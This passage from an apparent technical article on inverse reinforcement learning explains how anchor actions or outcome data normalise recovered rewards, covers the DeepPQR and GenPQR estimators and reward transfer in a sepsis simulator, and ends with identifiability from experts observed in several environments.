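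The interval is valid in large samples even if the classifier and the value estimates converge fairly slowly, because only squares and products of their errors remain. Van der Laan and colleagues fit these models on one part of the data and compute the correction on another, so that overfitting doesn't distort the correction. If η is the policy the expert would adopt after losing an option, the formula needs another term because η also depends on the estimates.

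In simulations with 10,000 recorded trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an expert who chooses again under new conditions. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 97.0 percent of the time in the first case and 94.3 percent in the second. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage in the second case was only 90 percent, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in small samples.

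The researchers also applied the method to two older studies, removing an action in each. In Gilleskie (1998), workers with an acute illness decide each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. If they could not see a doctor in the first three days, the discounted number of visits per illness would fall by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251) at a discount factor of 0.9. Hotz and Miller (1993) studied couples' choice of contraception. Removing sterilisation would change the discounted number of births by −0.006 (interval −0.018 to 0.006), because most of the couples affected would switch to temporary contraception. Both changes remove an option but keep the dynamics, so the predictions hold under any normalisation.

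In both studies the restriction also raises the estimated value of the policy, by 0.383 for the sick workers. This value counts only the rewards r. It leaves out the unobserved shocks, which are often the reason for a choice in the economists' version of the model, so the increase doesn't show that people are better off with fewer options. The same effect occurs in the machine example. If the owner may no longer replace a good machine, her discounted rewards starting from a good machine rise by 0.31, but her value including the shocks falls by 0.27. Someone who chooses freely can't gain from losing an option in this model, so it matters which of the two values a study reports.

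To estimate individual rewards, van der Laan and colleagues had to normalise. For the sick workers, they set the reward for going to work without seeing a doctor to zero in every state. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor at the onset of an illness was then 0.176 (interval −0.077 to 0.429) at a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.859 (interval 0.347 to 1.370) at 0.99. Both intervals assume the softmax model and treat the discount factor as known, so neither reflects how much the estimate changes with the discount factor.

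The intervals also assume that the anchor is true. That assumption is easy to doubt, since going to work is surely worse on some days of an illness than on others. An interval describes how the estimate would vary across repeated samples, but a false anchor shifts the estimate in the same way in every sample. Suppose the true reward for keeping the machine is 0 in both conditions, so that the owner of the improved machine would keep a good one 76 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes instead that replacing is worth 0 will get an interval around 86 percent. More data will narrow the interval around 86 percent and make it less likely to contain 76 percent.

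## Recovering a normalised reward with a classifier and regressions

In the machine example, we knew the owner's probabilities and the effects of her actions, so we could solve for each normalised reward exactly. An analyst with real data knows neither and has only a list of recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. If a state consists of several continuous measurements, the analyst may never see the same state twice. The policy and the long-run values therefore have to be estimated with flexible models such as neural networks, and errors in either estimate carry over into the reward.

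### Working outwards from the anchor action

Geng and colleagues' method, DeepPQR, first estimates the policy using AIRL. It discards the reward that AIRL learns alongside the policy.

The next step estimates Q₀(s), the expert's long-run value of taking the anchor action a₀ in state s. Under the softmax rule, V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for every action, so the value of a state follows from the value of any one action in it. Applying this to the anchor, which has a known reward g, gives

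Q₀(s) = g(s) + γ E[Q₀(s′) − log π(a₀|s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. Only Q₀ is unknown. DeepPQR starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side for every recorded step in which the expert took the anchor action, trains a network to predict the results from s, and repeats with the network as the new guess. This is no harder than finding the long-run value for an agent who has only one action.

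The policy then gives the value of every other action, because Q(s,a) = Q₀(s) + log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s). The next state may be random, so a final regression estimates its average value for each state and action. Subtracting the discounted average from Q(s,a) leaves the immediate reward.

### Airlines and the markets they stay out of

Geng and colleagues tried DeepPQR on real decisions by 11 airlines about which of 1,770 pairs of US metropolitan areas to serve. They estimated the reward from data for 2013 and 2014 and tested its predictions on data for January 2015. They used staying out of a market as the anchor action and fixed its reward at zero. The state included the distance between the two areas, their populations, the number of competitors flying non-stop and whether the airline already served the market.

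Some of the results look sensible. American Airlines' five most profitable markets all involved Dallas, its biggest hub, and DeepPQR predicted the January decisions better than a method that assumes a linear reward. But, as with any normalisation, a good fit is not evidence that the anchor is correct.

The researchers also raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, especially the smaller ones, but American became more likely to. Geng and colleagues attribute American's increase to factors missing from the data. For example, a market that is attractive for unrecorded reasons may draw in both American and its competitors, so the competitors seem to attract American. Normalising can't remove this bias, because it is already in the estimated policy. This prediction doesn't test the anchor either, because the number of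 competitors is part of the state. Unless the dynamics change too, the prediction can be computed from the policy alone.

The anchor is plausible for an airline that has never flown a route. For one that already serves it, staying out presumably means withdrawing, which could cost money or free aircraft for better use. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors' example of firms entering and leaving markets shows how much wrongly setting such a reward to zero can matter. The data are also puzzling because four of the 11 airlines (TWA, America West, Northwest and Continental) had merged with others before 2013.

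### Using every recorded step

DeepPQR estimates Q₀ only from the steps in which the expert took the anchor action, so a rare anchor leaves it with little data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents GenPQR, which avoids this and works with any reference policy μ. It applies the recovery formula, r = Q − μQ + g, to estimates:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, log π̂(a|s).
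2. Set Q̂ to zero. For each recorded step from s to s′, compute the target y = log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q̂(s′,b). Train a regression to predict y from s and a, use it as the new Q̂, and repeat.
3. In each state, subtract the average of Q̂ under μ and add g(s).

The second step is fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate the value of a fixed policy from recorded data. In the machine example, the reward for replacing is set to 0. The first pass makes Q̂ equal to log π, and subtracting gives a reward of 1.39 for keeping a good machine and 0 for keeping a worn one. The second pass gives 1.84 and 0.46, which are exact. It converges this fast only because replacing always leads to a good machine. In general, each pass multiplies the remaining error in Q̂ by about γ.

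A step can be useful here even if the expert didn't take the anchor action in it, because the target uses the anchor action's value in the *next* state, which the regression can predict whatever the expert did there. The subtraction also makes DeepPQR's final regression unnecessary.

GenPQR can be extended to continuous actions, such as steering angles, by replacing the classifier with an estimated probability density. The reference policy then has to spread over a range of actions, because the expert almost never takes any one exact action.

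### Any imitation method can supply the policy

GenPQR uses only log π̂ from its first step, so it doesn't matter which compatible reward the imitation method used, or whether it used one at all. But the method must estimate the expert's probabilities accurately, which good performance doesn't guarantee. A robot that always takes the expert's most likely action may score well, but its log-probabilities are not a usable estimate of the expert's.

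The researchers compared several combinations in a simulated problem adapted from Geng and colleagues. The problem has five continuous state variables, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action has a true reward of zero. The next table shows results with 1,000 training runs of ten steps each, averaged over 100 repetitions. Prediction loss measures how badly the policy predicts new decisions. Reward error is the mean squared difference between the recovered and true rewards.

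| Reward | Prediction loss | Reward error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, cloned policy | 1.546 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, AIRL policy | 1.608 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, AIRL policy | 1.608 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's own state-only reward | 1.608 | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log of the AIRL policy | 1.608 | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The last four rows use the same policy and so have the same prediction loss, but their reward errors range from 0.63 to 3.40. AIRL's own reward does badly because the true reward depends on the action.

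Cloning was more accurate than AIRL, and the whole procedure took about 5 seconds with cloning and 26 with AIRL. The choice of regression also affected the error, which was 1.07 for either policy when boosted decision trees replaced the neural network in the second step.

### Converting one normalised reward into another

Suppose a study reports rewards under an anchor that a reader doesn't believe. The reader can convert them without the original records of behaviour, as long as she knows the dynamics and the discount factor. Let r be the published reward, and μ′ and g′ the reference policy and average reward that she prefers. She solves

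Q′ = r − g′ + γPμ′Q′

and computes r′ = Q′ − μ′Q′ + g′. This is the usual recovery formula with r in place of log π. It works because r and log π differ only by a shaping term, and the new normalisation replaces whatever shaping r contains.

When replacing is worth 0, the machine's rewards are 1.844 for keeping a good machine and 0.458 for keeping a worn one. We can convert these to rewards where keeping is worth 0 instead. Always keeping a worn machine has a long-run value of 0.458/(1 − 0.5) = 0.916, so Q′(good, keep) = 1.844 + 0.5 × 0.916 = 2.303. Replacing earns nothing now and leads to a good machine, so its Q′ is 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.151 in both states. Subtracting the value of keeping in each state gives −1.15 for replacing a good machine and 0.24 for replacing a worn one, the same rewards as before.

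The normalisation can use any set of linear conditions on the reward, not just a fixed average in every state, as long as exactly one shaping term makes the reward satisfy them. Requiring only that the reward averages zero over all states would not be enough, because the shaping term has one free number per state and a single condition can't determine them all.

Economists often want a single coefficient, such as the running cost of an engine per mile, instead of a reward for every state and action. Van der Laan and colleagues define this coefficient as the slope of the best linear fit to the normalised reward. The slope still has a clear meaning if the true reward isn't linear, but like the reward, it depends on the normalisation.

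### What the error depends on

Let û be the estimate of u = log π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C × { ‖Q̂ − Q‖ + (1 + γ√D/(1 − γ)) × ‖û − u‖ },

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square error over the states and actions in the data. Q is the exact long-run value of following μ when û − g is the reward, so ‖Q̂ − Q‖ measures only the error of the regressions. The policy's error is ‖û − u‖.

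The policy's error has a larger multiplier because Q̂ sums log-probabilities over all future periods, and their errors can accumulate. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99.

C and D measure how well the data cover the reference policy μ. C is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s), where π is the expert's policy. It is 1 if μ is the expert's own policy, and at most 5 if the expert takes the anchor action at least a fifth of the time in every state. D is C multiplied by two more ratios, which compare the states in the data with those that someone following μ would visit in the long run.

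D can be infinite even in simple problems. Someone who always replaces the machine will only have a good one, while the owner's records include many worn ones. The bound then doesn't apply, although the recovery formula still gives the exact reward. Rust's bus engines have the same problem, since an engine that is replaced every month never reaches a high mileage. This seems to be a limitation of the proof, not of GenPQR. Elsewhere the researchers use a weaker condition, which concerns only the states and actions reached by starting from a recorded step and then following μ. The same argument works with that condition, and the machine satisfies it.

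The reward is hard to recover when the expert is nearly deterministic, because it depends on the logarithm of probabilities that are close to zero. Suppose the expert takes an action once in 1,000 times and the classifier estimates once in 500. Its predictions are hardly any worse, but log π̂ is off by 0.69, the same error as estimating 0.25 for a probability of 0.5. The full bound for fitted Q-evaluation therefore multiplies the policy's error by 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the true and estimated probabilities of every action. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the analyst needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy because of this factor alone.

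To keep extreme values from destabilising the estimates, the researchers raise any probability below 0.01 to about that level. This makes a one-in-1,000 action look ten times as common as it is, an error of 2.3 in log π̂ that more data won't remove.

### Rare anchors and many actions

The researchers tested the effect of a rare anchor by giving DeepPQR and GenPQR the same AIRL policy in the same simulated problem. The table shows the mean squared error of the reward, again averaged over 100 repetitions.

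| Training runs | Steps with the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has a large advantage when the anchor action is rare and a small one when it is common, as one would expect if the advantage comes from using the steps where other actions are taken. Even in the rare case here, the anchor action is taken in about one step in six. In Rust's model, the anchor action is replacing an engine, which Zurcher chose in at most about one monthly decision in 70, since the engines he replaced had lasted almost six years on average.

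In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of runs at 2,500 and increased the number of actions from 5 to 40, which reduced the number of anchor steps from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4, while GenPQR's was below 0.5 with either a cloned or an AIRL policy.

### Outcome data in place of an anchor

An analyst who doesn't trust any anchor may be able to measure g instead, as in the earlier hospital example, where μ = π. The hospital's outcome records needn't show the treatments, because GenPQR can take π from one set of records and g from another. This works if the outcomes measure what the doctors care about. Van der Laan and colleagues also allow the outcomes to come from another known policy, which then serves as μ.

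A simulation with 20 actions tested this idea. The researchers used 2,500 runs with actions but no rewards, and between 100 and 5,000 separate runs with outcomes but no actions. One action again had a true reward of zero, so the anchor was correct.

| Normalisation | Reward error |
|---|---|
| Anchor, DeepPQR | 2.253 |
| Anchor, GenPQR | 0.443 |
| Outcomes from 100 runs | 0.452 |
| Outcomes from 250 runs | 0.319 |
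| Outcomes from 1,000 runs | 0.234 |
| Outcomes from 5,000 runs | 0.210 |

With 5,000 outcome runs, the error was less than half of GenPQR's error with an anchor, and lower in all 100 repetitions. This is partly because the outcomes are additional data. Coverage probably helps too, since C is 1 when μ is the expert's policy, whereas a single anchor accounts for only a small share of the steps when there are 20 actions.

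When the researchers supplied the true policy and the true average outcomes, the error fell to 0.097. The remaining error comes from estimating Q. They ran only eight passes of fitted Q-evaluation, after which up to 43 percent of the initial error in Q̂ can remain (0.9⁸ = 0.43), so more passes might have reduced the remaining error.

### False anchors and unknown units

All the GenPQR experiments are simulations in which the normalisation is true, the expert follows the softmax rule, and the analyst knows the discount factor and the temperature. They measure how accurately GenPQR finds the reward that a correct normalisation selects, but not how far off the reward would be if the anchor were false or the outcomes measured the wrong thing.

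Geng and colleagues tested DeepPQR with a false anchor. They made the true reward depend only on the state, chose an action at random and assumed that its reward was zero. AIRL, whose state-only assumption was correct in this test, recovered the reward most accurately. The test is an extreme case because the assumed anchor reward is wrong by the full reward in each state.

Geng and colleagues also tested DeepPQR with wrong values for its other assumptions. When DeepPQR assumed a discount factor of 0.9 but the expert cared only about immediate rewards, maximum-entropy IRL was more accurate, because it treats long-run values as rewards and the two are the same for this expert. When DeepPQR assumed a temperature of 1 but the true one was 0.1, its error rose sharply. With a zero anchor, the wrong temperature multiplies every reward by the same number, here ten, so their order stays correct. Geng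 and colleagues show that an analyst who knows the average true reward in the data can use it to correct the scale.

A wrong temperature is a bigger problem when outcomes fix the normalisation, because it distorts the reward instead of just rescaling it. GenPQR adds log π, whose scale depends on how randomly the doctors act, to outcomes measured in their own units, such as days of survival. A wrong temperature therefore changes the relative weight of the two. The temperature can't be estimated from the outcome data, because they provide only one number per state and the normalisation uses all of them. In the simulation, the temperature was 1 and the outcomes were already in the right units, but a hospital would have to find the temperature that converts log π into the outcomes' units some other way.

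## Carrying a reward to new dynamics in a sepsis simulator

A reward recovered from one hospital's records could help plan treatment at another hospital, where patients respond differently. The plan would then depend on estimates of both the reward and the second hospital's dynamics, each made from limited data. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how errors in the reward carry over into the plan. They compare two procedures on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

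### One reward in two environments

The expert acts in a source environment, and a new agent acts in a target environment. The two environments share their states, actions and reward r(s,a), but the dynamics (P₁ and P₂), discount factors (γ₁ and γ₂) and temperatures can differ. The expert's temperature is 1 by convention, so a target temperature τ₂ of 0.05 is a twentieth of the expert's. The goal is to score well on the expert's reward under new conditions, whereas Rust wanted to predict what Zurcher would do.

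Neither data set contains rewards. The source data are steps taken by the expert. The target data can come from any policy, good or bad, because they are used only to show where actions lead.

The anchor fixes the one free number per state. Hao and colleagues recover the reward with the same formula as GenPQR, with q₁ in place of Q:

q₁ = log π − g + γ₁P₁μq₁ and r = q₁ − μq₁ + g.

The analyst still has to estimate the expert's policy, the source transitions that determine q₁, and the target transitions. The last of these enter the planning equation

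q₂ = r + γ₂P₂V₂,

where V₂ is the smoothed maximum of q₂ over actions at temperature τ₂. The softmax of q₂/τ₂ is the policy for the new environment.

### Solving in two stages or all at once

The modular procedure works in sequence:

1. Find a q₁ that satisfies the source equation as closely as possible.
2. Subtract its average under μ and add g, which gives the reward.
3. Treat this reward as known and find a q₂ that satisfies the target equation.

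A team can finish the first two steps without target data and reuse the reward in many settings. But the third step uses the reward unchanged, including any error from the first step.

The coupled procedure replaces r in the target equation with its formula in terms of q₁ and solves for q₁ and q₂ together. The target data can therefore also change q₁.

Both procedures measure the error in an equation by its residual, the difference between its two sides. A second set of numbers weights the residuals. Training alternates between raising the weights where the residuals are largest and adjusting the q-values to shrink them. It also penalises large q-values, which keeps the solution stable.

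With unlimited data, the two procedures give the same answer. They differ only in how errors from limited data and imperfect fitting reach q₂.

### Correcting a leftover error

The machine example from the earlier sections shows what the coupled procedure gains. Suppose an analyst sets the reward for replacing to 0 and stops the recovery after one pass, when q₁ is log π. The reward she recovers for keeping a good machine is then 1.39 instead of 1.84. If she uses it to plan for the improved machine, which no longer wears out, she predicts that the owner keeps a good machine with probability 0.80, while the correct figure under this normalisation is 0.86.

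The residuals of the source equation contain the missing amount. The residual is 0.5 × (−0.693) = −0.347 for keeping a good machine and 0.5 × (−1.609) = −0.805 for replacing a machine in either condition. Someone who always replaces gets −0.805 in every period, a discounted total of −1.609. Someone who keeps a good machine once and replaces from then on gets −0.347 + 0.5 × (−1.609) = −1.151. Subtracting the anchor's total of −1.609 from this gives 0.458, the amount missing from the reward of 1.386.

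In general, the correction is the discounted sum of the residuals that follow each action under μ, minus the same sum for the anchor. The coupled procedure never computes it separately. Hao and colleagues prove that, near the right answer, eliminating q₁ from the joint equations leaves a target equation that already contains the correction. This removes the first-order effect of a small source residual, so the target values no longer shift in proportion to its size. The remaining effects are much smaller, on the order of products of errors.

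Several other errors remain. If the analyst has the wrong transition probabilities for the source, the sum of residuals leads to the solution of the wrong equation. Errors in the target transitions affect both procedures equally. Errors in the estimated expert policy also remain, because they change log π. Hao and colleagues derive a further correction for policy errors, but their main analysis treats the policy as known, and the coupled method in their experiment omits this correction. No such correction can fix a false anchor, since both procedures converge on the reward the anchor selects.

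Coupling also has this advantage only if the modular procedure leaves a residual in its source equation for coupling to remove. Without one, the two procedures would have the same first-order error. Hao and colleagues say that coupling need not do better in every finite sample, because the joint problem is larger and has its own estimation difficulties.

### Simulated patients

The experiment uses the sepsis simulator from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). It tracks four clinical variables and offers three treatments: antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A doctor can give or withhold each treatment, so there are eight possible actions. Hao and colleagues reduced the simulator to 128 states, few enough for them to compute the correct answers and measure every error directly.

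An artificial expert follows the soft-optimal policy for the simulator's outcome score. The score is +1 when all the patient's readings are normal without treatment, −1 when at least two are abnormal, and 0 otherwise. The anchor action is giving no treatment, and its reward g(s) in each state s is its expected outcome score.

The target environment has slightly different transition probabilities from the source environment. An average of 1.5 percent of the probability, and at most 2.6 percent, moves from some next states to others. The discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.975. Each episode has 20 steps. The target data always contain 25,000 episodes, while the source data vary from 2,500 to 12,500 episodes to imitate a setting where expert demonstrations are scarcer than ordinary records.

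Hao and colleagues also tested a variant, Coupled-Offset, which starts from the finished modular solution and learns a joint correction to it. The table shows averages over 100 runs with 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. All errors are mean squared errors. Regret is the value lost in the target environment by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

| | Modular | Coupled-Offset | Coupled |
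|---|---|---|---|
| Error in q₁ | 1.105 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Error in the reward | 5.63 | 18.62 | 4.76 |
| Error in q₂ | 5.41 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Error in target state values | 83.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The coupled method reduced the error in q₂ by 41 percent and the error in state values by 92 percent. The gap between the methods narrowed with more source data, which the theory predicts if the modular method's extra error comes from the source residual. The coupled methods still did better in the target environment in a further test with a larger change in dynamics, which moved 8.8 percent of the probability on average.

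The methods also differ in how heavily they penalise large values of q₁, with a weight of 100 in the coupled objective and 1 in the modular one. When Hao and colleagues removed the penalty from the coupled objective, its target values and regret remained competitive, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the gains in those two measures. It does seem to explain much of the accuracy in q₁, which got substantially worse without it.

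The experiment also doesn't include a modular method that solves the source equation exactly. With 128 states and eight actions, that equation is a small linear system wherever the data cover it, but Hao and colleagues trained all three methods by gradient steps from a noisy starting point. Although they report that training had converged, we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain against an exact solver.

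### Better values, nearly the same decisions

Regret fell consistently across runs, but by less than 2 percent, from 0.171 to 0.168. Higher target temperatures gave similar results, with regret falling from 0.0595 to 0.0570 at a temperature of 0.2 and from 0.0554 to 0.0546 at 0.4.

Hao and colleagues find that almost all of the modular method's error in state values, 82.7 out of 83.4, comes from misjudging how well patients would do under the treatments it chose. Those treatments were mostly sensible: choosing treatments that differ from the best policy's contributes only 0.016 to the error, and that figure is about the same for all three methods.

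This can happen because a decision depends only on the relative values of the actions in a state. If every recovered reward were 0.2 too high, every value would be 0.2/0.025 = 8 too high with a discount factor of 0.975. The mean squared error in state values would be 64, but no decision would change. The modular method's errors are not this uniform, but if all the actions in a state share part of an error, that part doesn't affect the choice between them.

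Errors that differ between actions may still be too small to matter. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) analyses an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the best action is worth 2 more than the next best, and each estimate is off by less than 1, the agent still chooses the best action. When the best two actions are rarely close in value, regret therefore shrinks faster than the error in the estimates. In the paper's simulation, regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded steps, although earlier analyses guaranteed only 1/√n.

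The theorem doesn't cover soft policies like those in the sepsis experiment. But at a temperature of 0.05, the best policy gives its preferred action an average probability of 84 percent, so similar reasoning should apply. When actions are worth nearly the same, choosing the wrong one also reduces the return only slightly.

The error in state values weights all 128 states equally, while regret depends on the states that patients reach. Some of the improvement may therefore be in states that hardly affect regret.

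There was also little regret to remove. A discount factor of 0.975 gives a horizon of about 40 steps, so the modular method's regret of 0.171 is a loss of about 0.004 per step. Hao and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that is proportional to the unsquared error in q₂, with a multiplier that contains 1/((1 − γ₂)τ₂), which is 800 here. The limit correctly shows that low temperatures can magnify errors, but it is far too loose to predict the regret.

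The simpler modular method would have chosen treatments in this simulator almost as well as the coupled method. The coupled method's advantage would matter more to a hospital that wanted to forecast how patients would fare under a new policy, or to decide whether to adopt it.

### An error on the anchor reaches every reward

Coupled-Offset and Coupled have the same overall error in q₁, 0.083, but Coupled-Offset has almost four times the error in its rewards. Hao and colleagues explain this by looking at the anchor action alone, which is giving no treatment. For that action, the mean squared error in q₁ was 489 for Coupled-Offset and 122 for Coupled.

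The recovery formula subtracts the anchor's q₁ from every other action's. If a₀ is the anchor and e(s,a) is the error in q₁, the error in the recovered reward is

e(s,a) − e(s,a₀).

Suppose the estimate for giving no treatment is 10 too high in some state and all the other estimates there are correct. The rewards for all seven treatment combinations will then be 10 too low. The analyst can still correctly compare the combinations with one another, such as antibiotics with ventilation, but she will get a badly wrong answer about whether to treat the patient at all.

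The overall error conceals the large errors on the anchor action, withholding treatment, because it weights each state and action by how often they occur in the source data. The average can be as low as 0.083 despite these errors only if the expert almost never withheld treatment in the states where they occur. The same weighting does not hide them in the reward error, which includes the anchor's error whenever the expert takes any other action in that state. An analyst should therefore check the accuracy of q₁ on the anchor separately, or choose a reference policy that the expert's data cover better.

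Coupled-Offset learned the least accurate rewards of the three methods but still matched the best regret. When the penalty on q₁ was removed, the coupled methods also planned well in the target environment, even though their rewards drifted away from the correct ones. Good performance after transfer is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the correct reward. This matters to anyone who wants to interpret the reward itself, for instance to find out what doctors are trying to achieve.

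### From the simulator to a hospital

The artificial expert is soft-optimal by construction. Its temperature is also known, which Hao and colleagues name as a limitation. Real clinicians vary in skill and make mistakes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) notes, and pooled records from several hospitals may mix several temperatures. Clinicians also act on things that the records omit, such as how frail a patient looks. This biases the estimated policy, as with the airlines, and also the estimated dynamics. Oberst and Sontag list such confounding among the main problems in judging treatment policies from past data.

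The experiment also assumes that both environments share one reward for each state and action. The simulator's outcome score breaks this assumption because it depends on the patient's *next* state, so a treatment's expected score can change when the dynamics change. With at most 2.6 percent of the probability moved and scores between −1 and 1, the change is at most 0.05, but under the larger shift it could reach 0.31. The problem doesn't show up in the results because Hao and colleagues judge every policy by the transferred reward, not the outcome score. It could be serious in a hospital. If doctors prescribe a drug because it usually works, the recovered reward reflects the drug's success rate in the source hospital, and the planner then uses that reward in a hospital where the drug may work less well.

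Two hospitals may also have different goals. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) applied IRL to real decisions about vasopressors in intensive care, partly to see whether clinicians' true goals match the ones they state. Researchers also disagree on the reward for sepsis. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes one study that scored survival to 90 days as +100 and death as −100, while others used a clinical severity score or the predicted risk of death.

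This disagreement makes the anchor hard to set. In the simulator, g(s) is correct by construction, so the experiment never tests a false anchor. A hospital would have to specify the value of giving no treatment in every state. Setting it to zero everywhere would assign the same value to leaving a patient in septic shock untreated as to leaving a recovering patient untreated. An error that varies this much between states can reverse predictions under new dynamics, as it did for the improved machine.

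Finally, the data have to cover the relevant states and actions. Hao and colleagues built the target environment so that it never allows a transition that was impossible in the source. Their coupled guarantee also requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy would reach. To collect the target data, they used a policy that follows the expert 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the eight actions at random, so every action has a probability of at least 2.5 percent in every state. No hospital could choose a fifth of its sepsis treatments at random. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that clinical applications learn from past records and cannot safely explore new actions. If doctors never withhold treatment from the sickest patients, the records can't show what would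 happen without treatment, and with a no-treatment anchor every reward in those states depends on that missing information.

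## Learning one reward from experts in several environments

To plan for a second hospital, someone had to assume what giving no treatment is worth in every state. Observing the expert under other dynamics can sometimes replace this assumption. If her reward stays the same, her behaviour there depends on it in a different way, and few rewards are consistent with her behaviour in both settings.

### The machine before and after the improvement

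Suppose an analyst watches the machine's owner both before and after the manufacturer's improvement, which lets a good machine stay good when she keeps it. Any two rewards that explain her old behaviour differ by a shaping term for the old dynamics, c − γP₁c. If both also explain her new behaviour, that difference must also be a shaping term for the new dynamics, d − γP₂d, so with γ = 0.5 the two columns of this table must agree in every row.

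| | Old machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, good | c(good) − 0.5c(worn) | 0.5d(good) |
| Replace, good | 0.5c(good) | 0.5d(good) |
| Keep, worn | 0.5c(worn) | 0.5d(worn) |
| Replace, worn | c(worn) − 0.5c(good) | d(worn) − 0.5d(good) |

Keeping and replacing a good machine have the same entry in the right-hand column, so their left-hand entries must also be equal. That means c(good) − 0.5c(worn) = 0.5c(good), so c(good) = c(worn). The two rewards can therefore differ only by a constant, which does not change any decision in a problem that runs forever.

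To recover the reward, the analyst needs to know how much more the owner values a good machine than a worn one. Suppose the owner keeps a good machine 86.3 percent of the time after the improvement, which is log odds of 1.844. Both actions now leave her with a good machine, so these log odds equal the difference in immediate reward between the two actions. Before the improvement, the log odds were log 4 = 1.386, because keeping the machine also reduced her future value by half the difference in value between a good machine and a worn one. That difference in value is therefore (1.844 − 1.386)/0.5 = 0.916.

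Substituting this into r = log π + V − γPV, with the value of a worn machine set to 0, gives rewards of 0.69 for keeping a good machine, −0.69 for keeping a worn one and −1.15 for replacing either. The analyst previously had to assume that replacing earns the same in both conditions, but here it follows from the calculation. If the owner had instead kept a good machine 76 percent of the time, the same calculation would have given equal rewards for keeping in both conditions.

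The two records can also be used to check whether a single reward could explain the owner's behaviour. They provide four log odds, but a reward for two states and two actions has only three numbers apart from the constant, so three of the log odds determine the fourth. Here, the owner should keep a worn machine 44 percent of the time after the improvement. If she doesn't, no single reward explains her behaviour. An anchor action doesn't allow this check.

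### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume a finite number of states and actions and two soft-optimal experts with the same reward and a known temperature. The analyst must know both policies, both sets of dynamics and both discount factors exactly. The pair of environments must also be value-distinguishing, which means that

w − γ₁P₁w = u − γ₂P₂u

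can hold for every state and action only if w or u is constant. Under these assumptions, either the reward is unique up to a constant or no reward explains both experts.

The experts can differ in their discount factors instead of their dynamics. Comparing an impatient owner with a patient one, with the same reward and the same kind of machine, would also show how much of each choice is about the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this works if and only if actions affect the next state enough for an analyst to recover a state-only reward, like AIRL's, from a single expert. But the analyst has to know how patient each owner is.

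A deadline can also take the place of a second environment. Suppose the owner will scrap her machine for nothing on a known date. In the last period she considers only immediate rewards, so the log odds of her choices reveal the differences between those rewards. Her choices one period earlier then reveal how much the machine's condition matters to her. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for when a deadline is enough, including that the analyst knows what each final state is worth. If the owner could sell the machine at the end for an unknown price that depended on its condition, all the ambiguity would return.

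*Identifiability and generalizability* gives a matrix test for whether two environments are value-distinguishing, which is hard to see from the definition. For each action, the test places I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where each P is that action's table of transition probabilities, and then stacks the results for all the actions. With n states, the resulting matrix has 2n columns. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, its number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because the constant can never be identified. For the old and improved machines, the rank is 3, as required.

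The assumptions are the same as before, and additional experts add more blocks to the matrix. The condition seems easy to meet when the dynamics have no special structure. In 100 randomly drawn pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible.

### Preferences that no environment reveals

The condition always fails if part of the state, such as the weather or stock prices, evolves independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state. An owner may enjoy sunny days, but she can't change the weather, so her enjoyment never affects her choices and observing her in many climates would not reveal it.

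Such a preference doesn't matter for transfer either, as long as the weather stays outside her control. *Identifiability and generalizability* therefore gives a weaker condition for predicting behaviour in a third environment. Every reward that explains the first two experts leads to optimal behaviour there if and only if watching a third expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

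The paper tests the condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the state includes the wind direction. The reward can't be identified in this setting, and adding experts beyond the first four, each with a different wind pattern, made no difference. The recovered reward still produced optimal behaviour under an unseen pattern.

A model of a firm's investment gives a similar result. Its 400 states combine the firm's capital with a productivity level that the firm can't influence. With two experts, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity was 15 times as volatile as in the more volatile of the two observed environments. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment identified it exactly, including the constant, because no weighted sum of these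 three features is the same everywhere.

### Different enough for limited data

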